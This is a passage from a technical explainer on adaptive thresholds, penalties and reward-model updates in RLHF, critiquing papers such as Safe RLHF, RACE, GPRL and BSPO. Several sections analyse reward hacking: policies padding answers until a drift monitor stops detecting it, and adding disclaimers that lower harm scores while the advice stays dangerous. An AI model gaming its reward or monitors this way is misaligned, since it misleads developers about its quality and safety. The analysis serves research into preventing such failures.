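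The target pass rate is 25%, so nine completed images require about 36 starts. Excluding scoring, this takes as much compute as generating 14.4 full images, compared with 36 for completing all of them and 9 for an ordinary group.

The controller changes the threshold by raising it to a power:

$$T_{k+1}=T_k^{\,1+c_k\Delta_k},\qquad \Delta_k=P_k-0.25$$

Normally $c_k=\mu=0.12$. If the threshold has recently fallen while too many images pass, or risen while too few pass, the controller uses $c_k=\mu-\epsilon_0$ instead. Shen and colleagues intend this to reduce the gain and prevent oscillation. They claim that the threshold robustly tracks the 75th percentile of the scores, the score that 25% of images exceed.

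The formula can move the threshold the wrong way, depending on the scale of the scores. Raising a number to a power slightly greater than 1 makes it larger if it is above 1, but smaller if it is between 0 and 1. Shen and colleagues give the example of a score based on the cosine similarity between the prompt and the image, which can't exceed 1. On that scale, when too many images pass, the ordinary step lowers the threshold and lets even more through.

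The other case also has a problem, because the published value of $\epsilon_0$ is 2, which makes $c_k=-1.88$. This reverses the correction and makes it about 16 times stronger. The table shows the next threshold when 45% of images pass, a case where the threshold should rise.

| Current threshold | After an ordinary step | After a step with conflicting trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.649 |
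| 2 | 2.034 | 1.541 |

On either scale, one of the two cases moves the threshold in the wrong direction. Rescaling the scores therefore can't fix the published rule unless $\epsilon_0$ is also below 0.12. Shen and colleagues report that the threshold rose during training while the pass rate stayed near its target, so the code that produced their results probably differs from the printed formula or settings.

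The stability argument misses the sign problem because of a lost factor. It leaves out the trend correction and considers small errors around the ideal threshold $T^*$. Let $x_k$ be the difference between the logarithms of $T_k$ and $T^*$. Shen and colleagues derive the first of these equations, but the printed rule gives the second:

$$x_{k+1}\approx(1-\mu fT^*)\,x_k,\qquad x_{k+1}\approx(1-\mu fT^*\ln T^*)\,x_k$$

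When $T^*$ is below 1, its logarithm is negative and errors grow. With $T^*=0.5$ and a score standard deviation of 0.1, errors should shrink by 19% per step under the first equation but grow by 13% under the second.

The published argument would be correct for a simpler rule, $T_{k+1}=T_k(1+\mu\Delta_k)$, which moves every positive threshold in the right direction. In the example above, it would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.512. The rule is stable for small errors if $\mu$ is between 0 and $2/(fT^*)$.

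Even with this correction, the argument applies only to a fixed distribution of scores. For a policy that is learning, Shen and colleagues assume that the scores shift slowly relative to the controller. The steady error grows with the drift. At $T=0.5$, the simpler rule has a gain of 0.06, or $0.6\sigma$ in the example, so a drift of $0.02\sigma$ per step would leave the pass rate at about 28%, and a drift of $0.1\sigma$ at about 42%.

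Shen and colleagues report that training with the filter reached 98% of the unfiltered run's peak performance about 1.9 times faster. Removing the filter also lowered 13 of 15 final measures, though by no more than 0.023 on scales that mostly run from 0 to 1. This comparison removes the whole filter, so it doesn't show whether moving the threshold helped. A fixed threshold might have saved as much time.

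They also argue that filtering makes each update more reliable because the accepted images' rewards vary less. However, their calculation treats the mean reward of the accepted images as the learning signal, but Sync-R1 subtracts the group's mean reward before every update. A group of similarly good images therefore gives less noisy updates but also less difference in reward to learn from.

### Keeping groups that contain something to learn

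A controller can also filter whole groups of responses. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model, Qwen3-8B, to answer prompts and to write a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of weighted criteria for judging the answers. A smaller frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B, scores the answers against the rubric. As the policy improves, all the answers to a prompt may meet every criterion and get the same score, so GRPO has no differences to learn from.

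An earlier method, EvoLM, alternates between 50 steps of training the model to answer and 50 steps of training it to write rubrics. Chen and colleagues reproduced this kind of fixed alternation and tested it on 100 prompts. The share of groups with identical rewards stayed between 27% and 32% at each checkpoint up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. With 100 prompts, each figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, and the rise appears at a single checkpoint. The share of rubrics in a valid format also fell from 95% to 82% between the last two checkpoints, which may explain part of the rise.

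RACE sets aside a group of eight answers if the standard deviation of their rewards is at or below one threshold, initially 0.03, or if the share of nearly tied pairs is at or above another, initially 70%. If seven answers tie and one differs, 21 of the 28 pairs tie, or 75%. RACE would therefore set that group aside under these initial thresholds, even though one answer clearly stands out.

RACE discards a group if its answers are also nearly identical in wording and meaning. If the answers differ but the rewards don't, it attributes the failure to the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for later rubric training. But two quite different answers can be equally good, so a tie doesn't always mean the rubric is at fault.

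### Two controllers and a target out of reach

The first controller tries to keep the share of groups set aside at 20%. It smooths the measured share $q$ with an exponential moving average, giving $\hat q$, and divides the error by the target:

$$e=\frac{\hat q-0.2}{0.2},\qquad \sigma^*\leftarrow\sigma^*-0.003\,e,\qquad \tau^*\leftarrow\tau^*+0.003\,e$$

Here $\sigma^*$ is the threshold on reward spread and $\tau^*$ is the threshold on ties. If RACE sets aside 30% of groups, $e$ is 0.5, so the spread threshold falls by 0.0015 and the tie threshold rises by the same amount. Both changes let more groups through.

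No setting of these thresholds can let through a group whose eight rewards are exactly equal, because its spread of zero is never above the spread threshold. In RACE's training, 24.5% of groups had equal rewards, so the 20% target could not be met. If that share had been constant, the controller would have lowered the spread threshold to zero within roughly 90 steps of answer training and kept it there. In 95.5% of the equal-reward groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, so the usual cause was rubrics that every answer satisfied.

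The second controller sets how readily RACE switches between training answers and training rubrics. RACE switches to rubrics when a smoothed share of groups with high, nearly equal rewards reaches a threshold, initially 40%. It switches back to answers when the average rubric reward over five steps is no more than 0.005 above the average over the previous five. The controller adjusts both thresholds to aim for answer phases of 25 steps and rubric phases of 12. If answer phases run too long, it lowers the threshold for switching to rubrics.

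These phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second, which fits the explanation that a stronger policy satisfies its rubrics sooner. Rubric phases stayed close to 12 steps, but this is little evidence about the controller, because RACE needs two five-step averages before it can switch back, so every rubric phase lasts at least 11 steps.

During rubric training, the model writes eight new rubrics for a stored prompt, and the judge scores the two stored answers under each one. The reward for a rubric is

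$$\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the score gaps between the two answers under the old and new rubrics. If the old gap was 0.1, a new gap of 0.05 earns 0.5, while gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 both earn 1. A rubric therefore gains nothing by separating the answers more widely than the old one did, unless the old gap was below 0.05.

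The old rubric also determines which answer counts as better. If it ranked the pair wrongly, this reward is higher for new rubrics that repeat the mistake. If the two scores were exactly equal, a tie-breaking rule determines which answer counts as better, although only about 5% of the pairs that Chen and colleagues examined were near-ties.

### How much the moving thresholds add

After 500 steps of answer training, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, and scored higher on all eight. RACE's result covers three runs, while the EvoLM figures come from earlier work, so small differences in set-up could explain some of the gap. Chen and colleagues also varied parts of RACE. The last column shows RewardBench 2, which tests how well the rubrics help a judge pick the better answer.

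| Version | Benchmark average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Thresholds fixed at their starting values | 72.1 | 47.1 |
| Target of 10% of groups set aside | 71.4 | – |
| Target phase lengths of 10 and 5 steps | 71.4 | – |
| Fixed 50-step phases, with the group filter | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| No group filter | 70.8 | 48.7 |

Moving the thresholds added 0.9 points to the benchmark average, less than the filter or the flexible phases did. A poorly chosen target of 10% lowered the average from 73.0 to 71.4, which is worse than RACE did with fixed thresholds. About two thirds of that drop came from a single benchmark, BBH, so the averages may depend heavily on how one test happened to turn out.

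This is still the most direct test of threshold control among these methods, because it keeps the filter and stops only the adaptation. But it fixes both controllers' thresholds at once, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.9 points is due to each. RACE's 24.5% share of tied groups also isn't strictly comparable with the 27–44% under fixed alternation, since one figure comes from groups seen in training and the other from 100 fixed prompts.

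### When correcting drift blocks learning

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that controls the mix of qualities driving the reward, rather than a pass rate. The method, GPRL, uses a frozen preference model that compares responses along three learned dimensions. One might roughly correspond to factual accuracy and another to safety. GPRL calculates group-relative advantages separately for each dimension, rescales them to the same spread, and adds them with weights that depend on the prompt.

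To detect drift, GPRL measures how much the responses in a group differ along each dimension. Let $\alpha_l$ be dimension $l$'s share of the total variance. The drift measure is the KL divergence between the current shares and the starting ones:

$$D(t)=\sum_{l=1}^{3}\alpha_l^{(t)}\log\frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}$$

While $D$ is above 0.2, the controller increases the KL coefficient $\beta$, lowers the weight of any dimension whose share has grown, and raises the weight of any whose share has shrunk. Once $D$ falls back to 0.2 or less, the weights and $\beta$ gradually return to normal.

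If the three shares start equal, $D$ is 0.07 when they reach 50%, 30% and 20%, and 0.21 when they reach 65%, 20% and 15%. The controller would correct only the second change at the default threshold, but both at a threshold of 0.05.

Umer and colleagues found that a very low threshold did worse than both the default and no controller at all. Their explanation is that some concentration is part of learning. If the policy soon learns to make every response safe but still varies in accuracy, most of the remaining variance is in accuracy. A controller that corrects every shift would then reduce the weight on accuracy just when the policy needs that signal.

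Variance can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the policy learns to pad every response equally, the responses no longer differ in length. A dimension that rewards length would then account for less of the variance, and the controller would increase that dimension's weight. The monitor can therefore detect padding while it is spreading, but once every response is padded, the monitor may miss it and the controller may even reinforce it.

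With the default threshold, the controller made little difference at first and more as training continued. Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with preference models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. With the larger preference model, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with and without the controller were within 0.6 points of each other after one epoch. After three epochs, the win rate was 3.7 points higher with the controller, and GPRL reached 56.5%. After five epochs, the difference was 8.7 points, because the win rate without the controller had fallen. With the smaller preference model, the difference after five epochs was 10.9 points.

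It's less clear why the controller helped. After three epochs without it, $D$ was 0.11 with the larger preference model and 0.18 with the smaller one. Neither value would trigger a correction at a threshold of 0.2, so higher values earlier in the runs must have triggered any corrections. The controller also changes the weights and $\beta$ together, so part of its benefit could come from keeping the policy closer to the reference policy, which a developer could do without measuring drift. A run with a higher fixed $\beta$ would help separate the two effects.

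Most of GPRL's lead comes from sources other than the controller. With one dimension instead of three, and the controller still on, the win rate was 44.2%. Umer and colleagues don't prove that the controller settles, and they warn that poor settings could make $D$ oscillate. The controller updates the weights multiplicatively at every step while $D$ stays above the threshold, so a lasting but harmless shift could drive one dimension's weight close to zero.

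### A schedule tested only in hindsight

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) proposes a threshold that follows the average reward. Its method, ProFIL, trains reasoning models to stop once they have worked out the answer. A probe, a small classifier that reads a frozen model's internal activations, estimates how much of a response comes after that point. ProFIL gives zero reward and zero advantage to any response whose probe score reaches a threshold $\tau$, so a lower $\tau$ filters out more responses.

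Parekh and Goyal set $\tau$ by hand at 0.2 for programming problems and 0.5 for three other kinds of task. They then describe a schedule that could replace these choices:

$$\tau_t=0.2+0.3\;\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar r_t-0.1}{0.3},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where $\bar r_t$ is a moving average of the reward. The threshold is 0.2 when the average reward is 0.1 or less and rises to 0.5 when the average reward reaches 0.4.

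They applied the formula afterwards to three saved checkpoints from the programming task, using accuracy in place of average reward. At step 320, accuracy was 11% and the schedule gave $\tau=0.21$, almost the value they had chosen by hand. At step 440, accuracy was 18% and the schedule gave 0.28, which would have filtered out 21% of responses. They didn't train a model with the schedule, so the simulation can't show whether it would improve training.

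The schedule doesn't hold the pass rate steady either. At step 320, even a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 59% of responses, so the schedule's stricter threshold of 0.21 would have accepted at most 41%. At step 440, the schedule would have accepted 79%. A pass-rate controller would have done the reverse, loosening the filter when it accepted few responses and tightening it when it accepted many.

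Training with the schedule could also create a feedback loop that the simulation leaves out. ProFIL sets the reward of filtered responses to zero. If $\bar r_t$ includes those zeros, filtering lowers the average reward, which lowers $\tau$ and removes more responses. Calculating the average before filtering would avoid this loop.

### A steady pass rate with changing quality

A pass-rate controller fixes the share of responses that pass, whatever their quality. Suppose a filter accepts 25% of responses. If only 10 responses in 100 are good, at least 15 of the 25 that pass must be bad, however accurate the scores are. If training later makes 70 in 100 good, the same filter must reject at least 45 good ones. The pass rate would have to rise to keep the same standard of quality.

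The pass rate can also stay steady when the reward no longer measures what it was meant to, as in the padding example. If the overall distribution of scores doesn't change, neither does the pass rate, so the controller doesn't move the threshold.

The average can also hide differences between prompts. If the easy and hard prompts from the earlier example have equal numbers of responses, a threshold that accepts 30% overall accepts about 60% of the easy prompt's responses and 0.2% of the hard one's. The controller would meet its target exactly, but the policy would learn almost nothing about the hard prompt. A separate threshold for each prompt would fix the imbalance but would require enough responses per prompt to measure a pass rate.

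To hold quality steady, a developer has to measure it, for example by having people judge a random sample of accepted responses. The developer can then adjust the threshold using the share judged good instead of the pass rate. With 200 judgements and a true share of 80%, the standard error is about 3 points. That is accurate enough for occasional corrections, but collecting 200 judgements at every step would be too expensive. If raising the threshold doesn't raise the share of good responses, the developer needs to repair the reward.

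## Can the boundary stay fixed if the penalty or the reward model is updated instead?

A developer can leave a threshold fixed and instead adjust the weight of a penalty that keeps the policy on the right side of it, or update the reward model that produces the scores.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Take the medical assistant from earlier, which should be as helpful as possible while its average harm score $\bar c$ stays at or below a limit $L$. The developer trains it on the combined score $r-\lambda c$, where $r$ is the helpfulness reward, $c$ is the harm score and the weight $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. After each measurement, the weight changes by

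$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\bar c-L)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls, though never below zero, once the average is under it. In the terms of the previous section, this is a controller with only the second term, the one that accumulates past errors.

For a numerical example, suppose helpfulness and harm scores both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Their correlation is 0.5, because more detailed medical answers tend to be both more useful and more dangerous. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy for a given weight has an average helpfulness of $2-\lambda$ and an average harm score of $1-2\lambda$. With a limit of 0, a step size of 0.75 and a policy that reaches its optimum between measurements, the first three steps are:

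| Step | Weight | Average harm score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |

The weight settles at 0.5, where the average harm score is 0. A step size above 1 would make each overshoot larger than the last. Real policies also take many updates to respond to a new weight, and the weight keeps rising in the meantime, so oscillation is a common problem.

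### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used this method to train Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to be both helpful and harmless. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or harmful. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

The safety labels give the harm model, which they call a cost model, the absolute zero that comparisons can't supply. Its loss adds a classification term to the usual pairwise one:

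$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the cost, $y_w$ is the more harmful response of the pair, and $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a safe one. The last two terms amount to comparing each response with an imaginary one whose cost is 0. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful responses above 0 and the costs of safe ones below it.

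Ideally, every response would have a cost of 0 or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so Dai, Pan and colleagues limit the average cost instead, requiring $\mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0$. With $d=0$, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 satisfy the limit, since their average is −0.4. A larger $d$ leaves more room for error but still allows an occasional very harmful response.

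They report that the adaptive weight balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than seven fixed ones. In the medical example, a fixed weight of 0.5 would produce the same final policy as the adaptive weight. Adapting the weight helps because the developer doesn't have to know this value in advance, and seven trial values could easily miss it.

### A limit at the point where quality peaks

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) puts the limit on the reward itself. If true quality peaks at a certain learned score and then declines, the paper calls that score a proxy point and uses it as the limit. Multipliers then keep the average score from exceeding it.

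For a single reward, the effect is easy to calculate. Adding the limit to the KL-regularised objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[r]-L\big)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}+\lambda L$$

which has the same optimal policy as the ordinary objective with $\beta/(1-\lambda)$ in place of $\beta$. In the Gaussian example, the mean score would normally rise to 2 at $\beta=0.5$. If quality peaks at a score of 1.2, the multiplier settles at 0.4, and the policy is the one that a $\beta$ of 0.83 would have produced. So with one reward, the method is an automatic way of choosing the KL coefficient. With several rewards it can do more, because each has its own proxy point and its own multiplier, while a KL coefficient holds them all back together.

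To find a proxy point, a developer needs some measure of true quality and usually at least one run that goes past the peak. The point is also specific to that run, because a policy that reaches a score of 1.2 through padding will be worse than one that reaches it through thoroughness.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the constrained method as a baseline. They used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters in place of people, and proxy models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion. The constraint held the proxy reward near its limit, as intended, but the gold reward kept changing. The researchers conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to identify where overoptimisation begins, and they also blame the multiplier for making training unstable.

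### Choosing the limit and fixing the penalty

Even when the scores keep their meaning, the result depends on the limit. In the medical example:

| Limit on the average harm score | Final weight | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier determines the weight for a given limit, but someone still has to choose the limit. Partly for this reason, Primal–dual DPO, a 2025 method that brings multipliers to DPO-style training, was sensitive to its cost threshold.

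CS-RLHF, also from 2025, does without a multiplier. It uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the policy breaks the limit. In its simplest form, such a penalty turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}-\rho\,\max(0,\;\bar c-L)$$

The weight $\rho$ only needs to be at least as large as the multiplier's final value. In the medical example with a limit of 0, any $\rho$ of 0.5 or more gives an average harm score of 0. An ordinary fixed weight of 2 would push the harm score down to −3 and helpfulness to 0, because it keeps rewarding the policy for reducing harm below the limit. If $\rho$ is too small, the policy exceeds the limit. At $\rho=0.3$, for example, the average harm score would be 0.4.

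### What happens when the harm scores drift

Suppose the assistant learns to end every answer with a disclaimer, and the harm model lowers all its scores by 1 as a result, although the advice is as dangerous as before. The measured average is now below the limit, so the multiplier falls until it reaches zero, and the assistant ends up as harmful as if it had no limit. The table gives the average harm after retraining, on the original scale, for this kind of drift and for drift that halves every score. The limit is 0 throughout.

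| Change in the harm scores | Fixed weight of 0.5 | Multiplier | Fixed penalty above the limit ($\rho=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All scores halve | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The disclaimer subtracts a constant from every score, which doesn't change which responses are better, so it doesn't affect an ordinary fixed penalty weight. But that weight becomes too weak if the scores shrink. A multiplier corrects for the shrinkage by doubling, which restores the right policy with this limit. The multiplier can't correct for a shift in the zero point, because the limit is set on the same scale that drifts.

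If the harm model no longer distinguishes dangerous advice from safe advice at all, none of these penalties can help. With a multiplier, the constraint would still count as met whenever the average score was under the limit. The developer would have to repair the harm model itself.

### Keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable

Dai, Chen and colleagues propose a penalty that depends on how closely a response resembles the reward model's training data, not on its score. Their method, BSPO, also trains the reward model to predict the next token in the responses from that data. If a policy picks a token that these responses would never contain at that point, BSPO gives it the lowest possible value, and it leaves the values of other tokens unchanged.

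One test of whether unfamiliar tokens are a useful warning sign compared responses from a reinforcement learning run with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model about which was better in 75.9% of cases when the responses from the run had only familiar tokens, but in 58.1% when they had unfamiliar ones. Responses with unfamiliar tokens also became more common as training went on. This may explain why quality changed even when the proxy score was held steady.

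BSPO reached the highest gold reward of the methods tested, with all three sizes of proxy model. It also kept improving at KL distances where runs with a KL penalty had started to get worse. All the main results use a gold model to judge quality, and people are less consistent judges.

BSPO can't catch every error, because a response can consist entirely of familiar tokens and still get the wrong score. The 75.9% figure implies that the proxy reward model was wrong on about a quarter of comparisons between such responses. If its training data contained padded answers, BSPO would probably fail to penalise padding. BSPO also relies on some tokens having a probability of zero, which a softmax never gives, so a working version needs a small cutoff, which is another threshold to set.

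### Reweighting old comparisons

A developer who wants to repair the reward model may not need new data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain it on the original comparisons but give more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce. For a pair of responses sampled from the reference policy, the importance weight is

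$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\;\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

and the new loss is $-w\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$. If the policy has made the winner three times as likely and the loser half as likely, the pair counts 1.5 times. The chance that a person prefers one text to the other is the same whichever policy wrote them, so it cancels out of the ratio. On average, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on new pairs from the current policy.

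The weights matter most when a reward model is too simple to be right everywhere. For example, a model might be able to learn only whether longer answers are better or worse. Among the short answers in the old data, longer ones were usually better, but the current policy writes long answers, and among those, shorter ones are better. Ordinary training would reward length, while weighted training would penalise it, which is correct for the answers the current policy writes.

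Ackermann and colleagues show the same effect in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. With one fixed reward model, the true reward improved at first and then got worse. With weighted retraining after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible one in three rounds.

The difficulty with importance weights is their variance. In the Gaussian example at 2 nats, the average squared weight for a pair is $e^8$, or about 3,000, so a weighted estimate from $n$ pairs is roughly as noisy as an unweighted one from $n/3{,}000$. At that ratio, the 278,496 pairs used in the main language experiments would be equivalent to about 93 unweighted pairs. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the retrained model's error that also grows in proportion to the largest weight.

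### How strong the correction was

To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights, using

$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9+0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, so no pair's weight can exceed $10^{0.001}$, or 1.002. A pair that the policy has made $e^{40}$ times less likely still has a weight of 0.96. The reward model was therefore retrained on almost the same data as before, with almost equal weights. The paper suggests that an exponent of 0.001 is close to averaging the ratio over the tokens of a response, but for its 106-token answers, that would take an exponent of about 0.01.

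The method nevertheless produced much better policies. Every 100,000 samples, it retrained the reward model, made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and reset the value function. The value function is the network that PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm mostly used, trains to predict rewards. The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the trained policy's answers to reference answers.

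| Task and policy | DPO | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Three rounds of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

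The first row is an average over three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the new method. The other rows are single runs. The win rate on summaries also rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as the source of both the training labels and the final judgements. A fifth round improved the result only slightly, from 74.4% to 74.9%.

Retraining made the whole process 19% longer, from 549 minutes to 653 on eight graphics processors. Most of the time went on generating text, which both methods have to do.

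An ablation with Pythia 1B separates some of the changes:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| With the value function reset | 60.0% |
| With the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. Repeatedly replacing the reference policy is like lowering $\beta$. Ackermann and colleagues tried lowering $\beta$ directly in PPO and found that it improved performance, but PPO still did worse than their method.

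The other 4.2 points appear when the reward model is retrained, but the weights were so close to 1 that they probably didn't cause the gain. A simpler explanation is that a policy learns to exploit the accidental errors of one reward model, and a newly trained one makes different errors. Retraining with every weight equal to 1 would test this, but the experiments don't include that comparison. Larger exponents, which give the weights a real effect, did no better in another set of single runs. The win rate was 74.3% with an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% with 0.003, 74.3% with 0.01 and 72.2% with 0.03.

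The theory of reweighting is sound, and the full procedure seems to work, but the experiments are weak evidence that it works for the reason the theory gives. Reweighting also adds no new judgements, so if the policy starts to write in a way that none of the old responses resemble, there is nothing to give more weight to. The developer needs to know how likely the old responses were under the model that wrote them, which rules out comparisons collected from unknown models.

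### Feeding the policy's internal state to the scorer

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model at every training step. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states for each response as well as the text. The hidden states change as the policy changes, which is meant to let the reward model adapt.

An ordinary reward model condenses the prompt and response into one vector, $H$, and a small output layer turns this into a score. R2M adds an attention module that uses $H$ to pick out relevant information from the policy's hidden states, giving a second vector $\hat H$. The score comes from a mixture of the two:

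$$(1-\omega)\,\hat H+\omega H,\qquad \omega=\max\left(\tfrac12\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}+\tfrac12,\;\Omega\right)$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. At the start, $\omega$ is 1 and the scorer ignores the policy's hidden states. With $\Omega=0.6$, the setting for Llama-3-8B, their share rises to 40% a little before the middle of the run and stays there.

To train the new parts, R2M takes the group of responses that the policy has just produced for each prompt, treats the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, and applies the usual pairwise loss. Because the reward model assigns these pseudo-labels itself, R2M carries the same risk of confirmation bias as SSPO.

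A second loss term is meant to spread out scores that have become too similar. It standardises the scores in a group, turns them into probabilities with a softmax, and lowers the entropy of the result. But standardising removes the size of the gaps, as in GRPO. The term can therefore change the pattern of scores in a group, for instance by favouring a single standout, but it does not directly encourage larger gaps.

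The benchmark results are good. Huang and colleagues used RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B and win rates on summaries for Pythia 2.8B.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on stored preferences before the run | 30.5% | 67.3% |
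| Output layer updated during the run, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Language models other than the reward model judged these answers, so the improvement isn't just a closer match to the reward model's preferences. Llama's answers also became about 8% shorter, so padding is unlikely to explain the improvement. Replacing the policy's hidden states with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 25.4%, so the hidden states seem to have provided useful information.

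The results for the updated output layer show the risk of self-labelling. On summaries, updating the scorer from its own labels without the hidden states lowered the win rate by 8.4 points compared with leaving the scorer frozen.

Huang and colleagues also measured accuracy on 1,024 stored pairs from UltraFeedback. The frozen reward model picked the preferred response 72.3% of the time, and R2M picked it 78.6% of the time after training with Llama. This is a large gain, given that R2M got no new human labels. But the pairs weren't sampled from the trained policy, and accuracy on that policy's responses could be much lower.

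The theoretical argument for R2M is weaker. It bounds the scorer's error by the sum of two terms, and better use of the hidden states shrinks only one of them. The other grows with the distance the policy has moved and is the same for R2M as for a frozen reward model. A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove that the error is smaller.

R2M adds little computation because the reward model's main network stays frozen. With Llama, the attention module has about 34 million weights, compared with 8 billion in the reward model. The policy already computes its hidden states during its own update. Huang and colleagues report little extra memory or running time compared with plain RLOO. They suggest copying the attention module to the policy's machine if the policy and the reward model run on different machines, because sending the hidden states for every token could be slow.

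### Fresh preferences and relabelled experience

The most direct remedy is to have people judge the current policy's responses. In each of three rounds, Dai, Pan and colleagues generated responses with the model in training, collected rankings and safety labels for them, and trained new reward and cost models before the next round of reinforcement learning. The model soon handled most of the original safety prompts well, so from the second round on, researchers also attacked it to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

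Fresh labels add new evidence about quality, so they can correct errors that reweighting and self-labelling can't. But Lee and colleagues estimate that 1,000 new comparisons would cost $10,000 to $30,000 per round. A language model can do some of this work more cheaply, as when RACE rewrites its rubrics, but its judgements may also contain errors.

In control tasks, such as teaching a simulated robot to walk, updating the reward model also makes stored rewards out of date. The agent learns from a store of past experience, in which each action has a reward. PEBBLE, a method from 2021, learns the reward model from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour, and relabels the whole store each time new comparisons update the model. Suppose the old model gave a certain movement 0.8 and the new one gives it 0.2. Without relabelling, the agent would learn from both values, because movements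 made before the update would keep the old reward.

Relabelling only requires running the agent's existing behaviour through the reward model again. The same method works for stored pseudo-labels for text. If a developer labelled 20,000 answers with an old reward model and then replaced it, the labels still reflect the old model's errors until the developer rescores the answers.

### Why a new scorer needs a new threshold

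Relabelling makes the scores consistent with each other but doesn't show where the threshold should go. The straight-line conversion described earlier works only if the new model ranks responses in the same order as the old one, but a developer who retrains a reward model to fix its mistakes wants the order to change.

| Type of answer | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 2 | 2 |
| Padded | 2 | 0.5 |
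| Terse but correct | 1 | 1.2 |

With the old scores, a threshold of 1.5 accepts thorough and padded answers and rejects terse ones. No threshold on the new scores reproduces that sorting, but the new scores allow a better one. The developer has to decide whether terse answers are good enough, then set the threshold at 1 to accept them or 1.5 to reject them.

Adaptive penalties need the same attention, because a proxy point found with one reward model doesn't show where quality peaks under another. The developer has to find it again. Safe RLHF avoids part of this problem because new safety labels set the zero of each new cost model, but the scale can still change. If a new cost model's scores are 1.5 times as large, a margin of $d=1$ becomes looser, equivalent to 0.67 on the old scale. A multiplier carried over from the old model would also be too strong at first. In the medical example,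 a weight of 0.5 would act like 0.75 and lower average helpfulness from 1.5 to 1.25, until the weight had fallen to 0.33.

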